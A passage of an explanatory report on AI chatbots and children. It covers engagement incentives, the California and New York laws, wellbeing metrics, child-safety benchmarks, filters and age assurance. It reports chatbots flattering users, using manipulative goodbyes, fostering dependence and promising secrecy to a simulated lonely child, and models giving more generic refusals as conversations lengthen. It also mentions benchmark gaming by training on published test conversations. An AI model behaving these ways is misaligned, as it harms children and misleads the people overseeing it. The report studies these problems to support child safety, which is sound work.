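| Admit to being an AI | Little change, or slightly lower | A fuller disclosure reduced closeness to a robot in one experiment but not clearly in another |
| Don't claim feelings | Lower | Most 11- to 15-year-olds preferred the chatbot that claimed them |
| Let the child leave | Lower | Adults stayed longer after manipulative goodbyes |
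| Don't flatter | Lower | Adults were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot |
| Limit personal memory | Probably lower | Inferred from teenagers' efforts to preserve a shared past |
| Support friendships | Lower if the child spends more time with people; higher if they return to rehearse | No direct test |
| Give hints before answers | Longer conversations, but possibly fewer | Students in the Turkish trial had longer exchanges with the hint-giving tutor, but weren't free to go elsewhere |
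| Answer sensitive questions instead of refusing | Unchanged or higher | Inferred, since a child who gets a useful answer has a reason to return |

Most of the conflict comes from the targets about closeness, flattery and leaving. It also depends on which metric the company uses. A tutor that asks questions might raise minutes per session but lower the share of pupils who come back. Encouraging a teenager at midnight to go to bed lowers that night's minutes but may not change whether they return the next day.

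### When good behaviour pays

Some companies may do better commercially by meeting the targets. Parents often choose and pay for a young child's products, and they may stop using a toy that upsets their child at bedtime. Schools usually pay a tutoring company a fixed price per pupil, so extra chatting adds to the company's computing costs without bringing in more money. A company that loses the public's trust can face lawsuits and new laws, as Character.AI and OpenAI have.

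Some evidence supports this view. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, and it didn't manipulate users who said goodbye. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days of users' complaints.

Parents can only reward what they notice, though, and few will see how a chatbot responds when their child says goodbye at 11 p.m. About half of the parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment chose the relational chatbot for their child. Many teenagers use free products that their parents didn't choose. The people who complained publicly about GPT-4o recognised its flattery, but a 10-year-old may not.

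Schools have a different problem, because their pupils often use AI tutors too little. If a pupil spends two minutes a week with a tutor, a company that tries to raise this to an hour is probably acting in the pupil's interest. But a school that renews contracts based on minutes alone gives the company a reason to make the tutor entertaining instead of effective. Schools could avoid this by asking for results from tests that pupils take without the tutor.

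### Commitments and laws about engagement

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to optimise its model's responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is the right distinction, since time spent learning fractions is more useful to a child than time spent trying to leave a conversation. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't see the tests behind its releases. The same document explains that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so a ban on replies that discourage users from leaving may have no effect on notifications.

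The commitment would be easier to check if OpenAI published the metrics it uses to approve releases and said how large a drop in use it has accepted to make a model safer.

California came close to regulating the incentive to keep users engaged. BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) summarises an earlier version of SB 243 that would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement. The enacted law doesn't include this requirement. A June 2026 draft of SB 1119 defined sycophancy partly by its effect on engagement, but the final law only bars praise out of proportion to the context, which doesn't cover other ways of keeping a child talking.

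The signed text on GovBuddy requires a company to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. "You're leaving already?" would probably count as discouraging a break. "One more thing" is a harder case, because the chatbot might have something useful to add. The law allows some advertising based on what a child says they want during a session, so a company can still earn more from longer use.

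New York's law bars outputs that "optimize user engagement" in ways that supersede a chatbot's safety guardrails. An output seems to violate this clause only if it overrides an existing guardrail, so a company with no guardrail about goodbyes might not violate it if its chatbot presses a child to stay. The separate ban on emotional appeals would cover a chatbot that tells a child it needs them. The engagement clause applies to what the chatbot generates, so it may not cover a streak counter elsewhere in the app.

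New York's penalties may matter more than the clause. Under the New York State Senate's text, the attorney general can ask a court to make a company give up profits from a violation. If courts do this, manipulating children becomes less profitable, even for a company that could easily afford the fines.

### Time limits and break reminders

From July 2027, California will by default limit each minor to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Push notifications will also be off by default, whereas an earlier draft would only have blocked them at certain hours. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

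In the invented example, a typical teenager would stay within both limits under either policy, so the law would give the company no reason to choose policy B. The limits mainly affect the heaviest users, who may most need protection. But a determined teenager could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then switch to another's. The law also doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new session begins.

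The reminder that SB 243 requires every three hours is even less likely to affect an ordinary evening. SB 1119 replaces it with "usage reminders" and lets the company decide when to send them. A reminder can help a child who has lost track of time, but it probably does less for one who already wants to stop, as most of the adults who wrote back after saying goodbye apparently did.

Companies control how easily a child can ignore a reminder to take a break. If the largest button is "Keep chatting", many children will press it without reading the message. A better reminder would appear at a natural pause, offer to save an unfinished story for tomorrow, and let the child leave with one tap. The company should also check whether children leave, because otherwise it could show thousands of reminders a day that make no difference.

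### Measuring something better

A company could replace minutes of use with measures closer to what children need. It could judge a tutor by the skills pupils keep, testing them without the AI a week or more later. For a chatbot that helps with practical tasks, it could ask whether the child did what they set out to do. For conversation, it could track how often a chat ends at the child's first goodbye, or ask teenagers the next day whether they are glad they spent the time that way.

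Each of these measures is also a proxy, and a company that optimises for it can make it misleading. A chatbot judged by whether children meet their goals could steer them towards easy goals, or write the essay for them. A chatbot judged by whether conversations end at the child's first goodbye could become so dull that children leave early. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up given in the moment, but a teenager can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that has replaced their friends.

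Using several measures helps, especially if the company keeps at least one out of training and uses it only as a check. It also helps to set a minimum wellbeing score instead of adding wellbeing to minutes. In the example, requiring every released version to score at least 0.55 on wellbeing would exclude policy A, however many minutes it added.

Large companies can't easily argue that such effects are too small to measure. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 between two versions would need about 16 × 0.25² / 0.01² = 10,000 users in each group. A company with millions of users could easily run that test, but a start-up with 2,000 talking toys could not. The test would also require asking children about their feelings, so the questions should be few and optional, and the company should not store the answers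 in the chatbot's memory or use them for advertising.

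## Testing whether systems meet the targets

A company can easily write "does not foster dependence" into a specification, but checking whether a chatbot meets that target is much harder. Dependence develops in a child over weeks, and testers usually see only what the chatbot writes. They turn the target into a test in several steps, and each step leaves something out.

### From a target to a score

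Testers start with a written rule about behaviour they can observe. A chatbot can foster dependence by encouraging reliance, discouraging other help or making it harder to leave, so one rule might be: "If a child gives up time with people to chat, the chatbot does not welcome it." This rule does not cover a chatbot that never writes anything clingy but is easier company for a child than a sister is.

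*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) compiles 809 such rules from experts and earlier tests, each labelling one behaviour as good or bad. Even a narrow behaviour can be hard to define. In emotional conversations, models avoided "soliciting continued engagement" only 1.7% of the time, according to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The rate may be this low because the rule counts ordinary follow-up questions, such as "What happened next?", as attempts to keep the user talking.

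Example conversations come next. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that they skipped football practice to carry on with a story. A good reply might be, "The story will keep. Is something making practice hard, or did you just not feel like it today?" A bad one would be, "Good, I get you all to myself." Examples make the rule clearer, but they cover only the situations someone thought of, which may not include a teenager who asks a chatbot every morning what to wear.

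Testers have a second language model play the child, which lets them run thousands of conversations without involving real children. In ImpactBench, this simulated user has a hidden aim and raises certain points at set moments, so that every chatbot faces the same difficulties. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) asked three people to rate 100 messages from a simulated child aged 7 to 11. The raters judged 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like at all. A more serious limitation is that a simulated child can't come to depend on a chatbot, even if it writes "you're my only friend".

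A scoring guide then tells a judge, usually a third language model, how to mark each conversation.

| Score | What the chatbot does when the teenager skips practice |
|---|---|
| 2 | Asks about practice and makes it easy to stop chatting |
| 1 | Continues the story without comment |
| 0 | Welcomes the choice or presents itself as better company |

A chatbot can score well on a guide like this without being much help, for example by repeating "talk to a trusted adult" in every reply. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin found that how often a model suggested involving an adult accounted for 77% of the variation in overall safety scores. But if the judge treated that suggestion as part of a safe reply, the scoring itself created some of that relationship.

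Finally, people check a sample of the scores. In Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), *CAREBench*, a second parent re-rated a set of replies and agreed with the first parent on 78% of them. Two raters will often agree by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The parents' kappa was 0.525, which means that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. In ImpactBench, the majority of an outside expert panel agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases, but on some rules the experts barely agreed with each other. Where experts disagree that much, a judge's score reflects one reasonable opinion among several.

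A perfect score would only show that the chatbot gave good replies. A teenager could still spend every evening with a chatbot that always asks about football practice, and another could ignore a clingy chatbot and go to practice. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that its scores are proxies and do not show what happens to users. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign teenagers to high- or low-scoring chatbots, then measure months later whether they could easily stop using them and still saw their friends.

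### Current benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing systems. Most child-safety benchmarks test a language model directly, but the non-profit project KORA has also tested apps. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a simulated child chatted with 11 apps through their normal user interfaces.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, June 2026 | Single replies from seven models | Failure rates from 2.3% (Claude Fable 5) to 58.0% (GPT-5.4) |
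| Arif and colleagues, May 2026 | Single replies and five-turn conversations, 13 models | Single replies when told the child's age: 4.98 out of 5 for Qwen-3.6-27B, 4.87 for GPT-5-Mini, above 3.8 for all |
| Herlin, early 2026 | Short conversations, 32 models | Median scores of 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's |
| KORA, 2026 | Short conversations, 11 apps | 47% of conversations failed; the best app got a B |
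| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, October 2026 | Six-turn conversations, ten models | Showed good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided harmful ones in 53.1% |

These scores can't be compared across rows, and most provide little evidence about dependence. Eight of the 12 categories in Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' benchmark concern people who use AI to harm children, such as by writing grooming messages. GPT-5.4 was one of the benchmark's three judges and still had the highest failure rate, so favouritism towards itself can't explain the ranking. Nobody has calibrated the judge in Arif and colleagues' test against experts' scores, so the near-perfect results may partly reflect a lenient scoring guide.

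The results on dependence are poor. Herlin reports an average score of 27% on "parasocial attachment", one of the lowest for any risk. In ImpactBench, when the user was portrayed as a teenager rather than an adult, models were 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support without encouraging dependence, and 26.7 points less likely to offer small steps for the user to try alone. A Character.AI chatbot told a simulated lonely 10-year-old, "No judging, no leaving, ever. Secret's safe with me," even though the company had officially closed open-ended chat to minors by then.

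A good overall score can hide a weakness of this kind. KORA reports that the children's app MyDD.ai scored 88.3% overall and above 95% on sexual content, but only 61.9% on risks to development.

Benchmarks for companion chatbots are newer. *CompanionBench* (2026) is designed to separate useful support from a warm tone, and found that models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) rates the quality of emotional conversations but does not address dependence in long-term use. For younger children, Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* provides 2,312 prompts in 23 languages. In *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models and found that the more interactive ones tended to be less age-appropriate (a correlation of −0.48).

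### Long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After 40 messages in the voice of a devoted friend, another such message is a natural continuation, and the company's instructions have become a small part of the text. If the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the app may cut or summarise the beginning, which may remove the teenager's remark about skipping practice.

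Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study in which 15 models did about 39% worse on a range of tasks when users spread their instructions over several messages. That study tested ability, but conversations with children can also get worse as they go on. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* reports that models' first replies were usually safe but later ones often drifted towards the child's view of the problem. Some models helped a child keep secrets or became the child's main source of comfort. In an ImpactBench conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay.

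Models can also become less helpful as a conversation goes on, and a test that only checks for dangerous replies would miss this. Arif and colleagues found that quality fell by up to 0.959 points on a five-point scale after the first reply, mainly because models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. Telling a model the child's age raised its scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

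Five or six turns is also short. The 344 real chatbot conversations that 15 people aged 13 to 21 shared for *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averaged nearly 12 turns. Dependence also develops across conversations, so a better test would run the same simulated teenager for 30 evenings, with the chatbot's memory on, and have the teenager mention friends less and less. This could catch a chatbot that replies well every night but never responds to the change across evenings. apgard ai planned to release a benchmark of behaviour over time towards the end of 2026.

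### Updates and repeated testing

A company can change a chatbot's model, instructions, filters or memory without changing its name. The flattering GPT-4o update showed how quickly behaviour can get worse, and Herlin's scores show that newer models aren't always safer. OpenAI's scores rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. Grok's scores fell by about 11 points over three releases.

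Running the same conversations before and after every update would catch many such changes, provided there are enough of them. A chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next, so a rare failure may not appear in a small test. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a chatbot promises to keep secrets in one out of 50 conversations with a lonely child. KORA ran four conversations per risk on each app, which would give it about an 8% chance of catching this failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 conversations.

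KORA publishes its conversations so that others can check its work. But a company could train its model on them and get a better score without improving much elsewhere. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios private and replacing them regularly.

### Independent audits

Most benchmarks leave out much of the product that a child uses. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney, the head of assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, points out that calling a model directly often bypasses the app's instructions, filters, memory and parental controls. The Institute's staff instead set up accounts with a child's age, hold the conversations themselves and review the replies with child-safety experts. This can take weeks, and the product may have changed by then.

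Common Sense Media audited Google's AI search features using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). After more than 2,600 searches, the researchers reported that the features failed all five of their tests for severe harm. Google's AI Mode also fully completed the homework assignments they gave it.

Outside testers can see a product's replies, but only the company has records of how many real children try to stop using it and fail. Herlin has asked companies to share anonymised usage data, which would help researchers check whether good scores go with better outcomes.

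The independent audits that California will require could give outsiders a closer look, but only every two years. The law also requires a more frequent check. Eichen and Leong explain that from July 2027 a company must assess risks to children before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. The company does this assessment itself, and how often it must do so will depend largely on whether an ordinary update counts as a substantial modification.

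### What filters miss

In March 2026 OpenAI released six teen safety policies for other developers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A developer can paste them into gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely available model that classifies text, and use the model as a filter. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods.

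None of OpenAI's six policies covers emotional dependence. The organisation everyone.AI, which advised OpenAI, wrote a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance. A filter can recognise an offer to sell vodka from a single message, but it may need earlier messages to tell whether "I'll be here tomorrow" is a harmless remark or one of thirty such promises that month. OpenAI calls its policies a starting point and encourages developers to combine them with other safeguards.

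Yu and colleagues tested existing filters on 2,921 exchanges between young people and chatbots, of which 1,852 were risky. The best filter, Aegis, caught 45% of the risky exchanges using its own definitions of risk, and 66% when the researchers gave it definitions written for young people. OpenAI's Moderation API caught only 5%, though its definitions did not include many of the risks in the test, such as undue influence.

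The researchers then trained their own filter, YouthSafe, which caught 89%. That is a large improvement, but YouthSafe may do less well elsewhere, because its training and test data came from the same collection. Most of the test exchanges were also artificial. Each was a single message and reply, so the test didn't measure whether a filter can recognise a pattern over a whole conversation.

YouthSafe's flags would be wrong more often in real use than in its test. In the test, 88% of its flags were right, but 63% of the exchanges were risky. In the real conversations that young people shared, only 23% of exchanges were risky. If YouthSafe wrongly flagged safe exchanges at the same rate as in the test (about 21%), only about 56% of its flags would be right. That is accurate enough if a flag makes the chatbot reply more carefully, but not if it alerts a parent.

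### Finding out who is a minor

Protections for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor, and age assurance is sometimes wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors. A classifier that estimates age from how people write correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as minors | 90,000 | 90,000 |
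| Treated as adults | 10,000 | 810,000 |

The classifier misses 10,000 minors, and half of the 180,000 people it flags are adults. These results depend heavily on the share of users who are minors. If half the users were minors, the same classifier would flag 450,000 minors and 50,000 adults, so 90% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 50,000 minors.

Giving everyone the protections would cover every minor, but it would restrict all 900,000 adults instead of 90,000. How much that matters depends on the protection. Adults lose nothing of value if a chatbot stops making them feel guilty for leaving, so a company could easily apply that rule to everyone. Many adults would object to a two-hour limit or to losing the chatbot's memory, so estimating age makes more sense for those rules.

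Better age estimates would solve only part of the problem. In the test by Mock and colleagues, models failed on emotional dependence in 54% of scenarios by default and in 15% when told that the user was a teenager. If those rates applied here, the failure rate for minors would be about 19% with the classifier and 15% if everyone received the protections. Most of the failures with the classifier would involve minors whose age the company had estimated correctly.

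The privacy objection is that a company can't identify minors without checking adults too. It may have to analyse private messages, scan faces or collect identity documents from people who have done nothing suspicious. A leak could connect someone's name to conversations about their health or sexuality. Some people will stay away rather than be checked, including teenagers who most want to talk privately.

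California lets companies choose between determining every user's age and protecting everyone. The law treats an age bracket from a phone or app store as actual knowledge of the user's age, even though a child may have entered the age when setting up the device. Eichen and Leong report that, for users who come through a web browser, draft rules would accept facial age estimation, government identification or a cryptographic proof, but not a user's own statement of age. A cryptographic proof is the best answer to the privacy objection because it can confirm that someone is an adult without telling the chatbot company anything else, although someone still has to check the person's age first.

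### The review of 100 studies

Few of the protections that researchers have suggested for young people have been tested. In October 2026, Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI, published between 2019 and 2026. They identified 52 protective measures and recorded the furthest stage each had reached (proposed, designed, implemented or evaluated). They also counted 80 links between these measures and the risks they were meant to address.

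| Furthest stage reached | Measures (52) | Links between a measure and a risk (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 24 (46%) | 40 (50%) |
| Designed | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| Implemented | 14 (27%) | 25 (31%) |
| Evaluated | 13 (25%) | 14 (18%) |

When researchers said they had evaluated a system, they had often measured its technical performance, such as a classifier's accuracy or whether children completed a task. Lessons on privacy improved children's knowledge and the precautions they reported taking, but the studies did not establish that the children came to less harm later. Studies of companion chatbots suggested adding natural stopping points and encouraging users to contact friends, but nobody tested these changes for long enough to see whether users became less dependent.

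The review mainly covers research on how people use computers, and 71 of its 100 studies came from one conference series. It would miss tests that companies kept private and many medical ones. The counts therefore describe this body of research, not every protection in use.

Testing matters because some safeguards don't work as intended. In one study, step-by-step writing help, which is supposed to keep students thinking, made weaker students rely on the AI more. In another, a filter for sexual risk trained on conversations in which adults posed as minors did poorly on teenagers' real private messages. Children in several studies also found ways around safeguards, for example by rephrasing a request. None of the 100 studies retested a safeguard after users had had time to learn how to avoid it.
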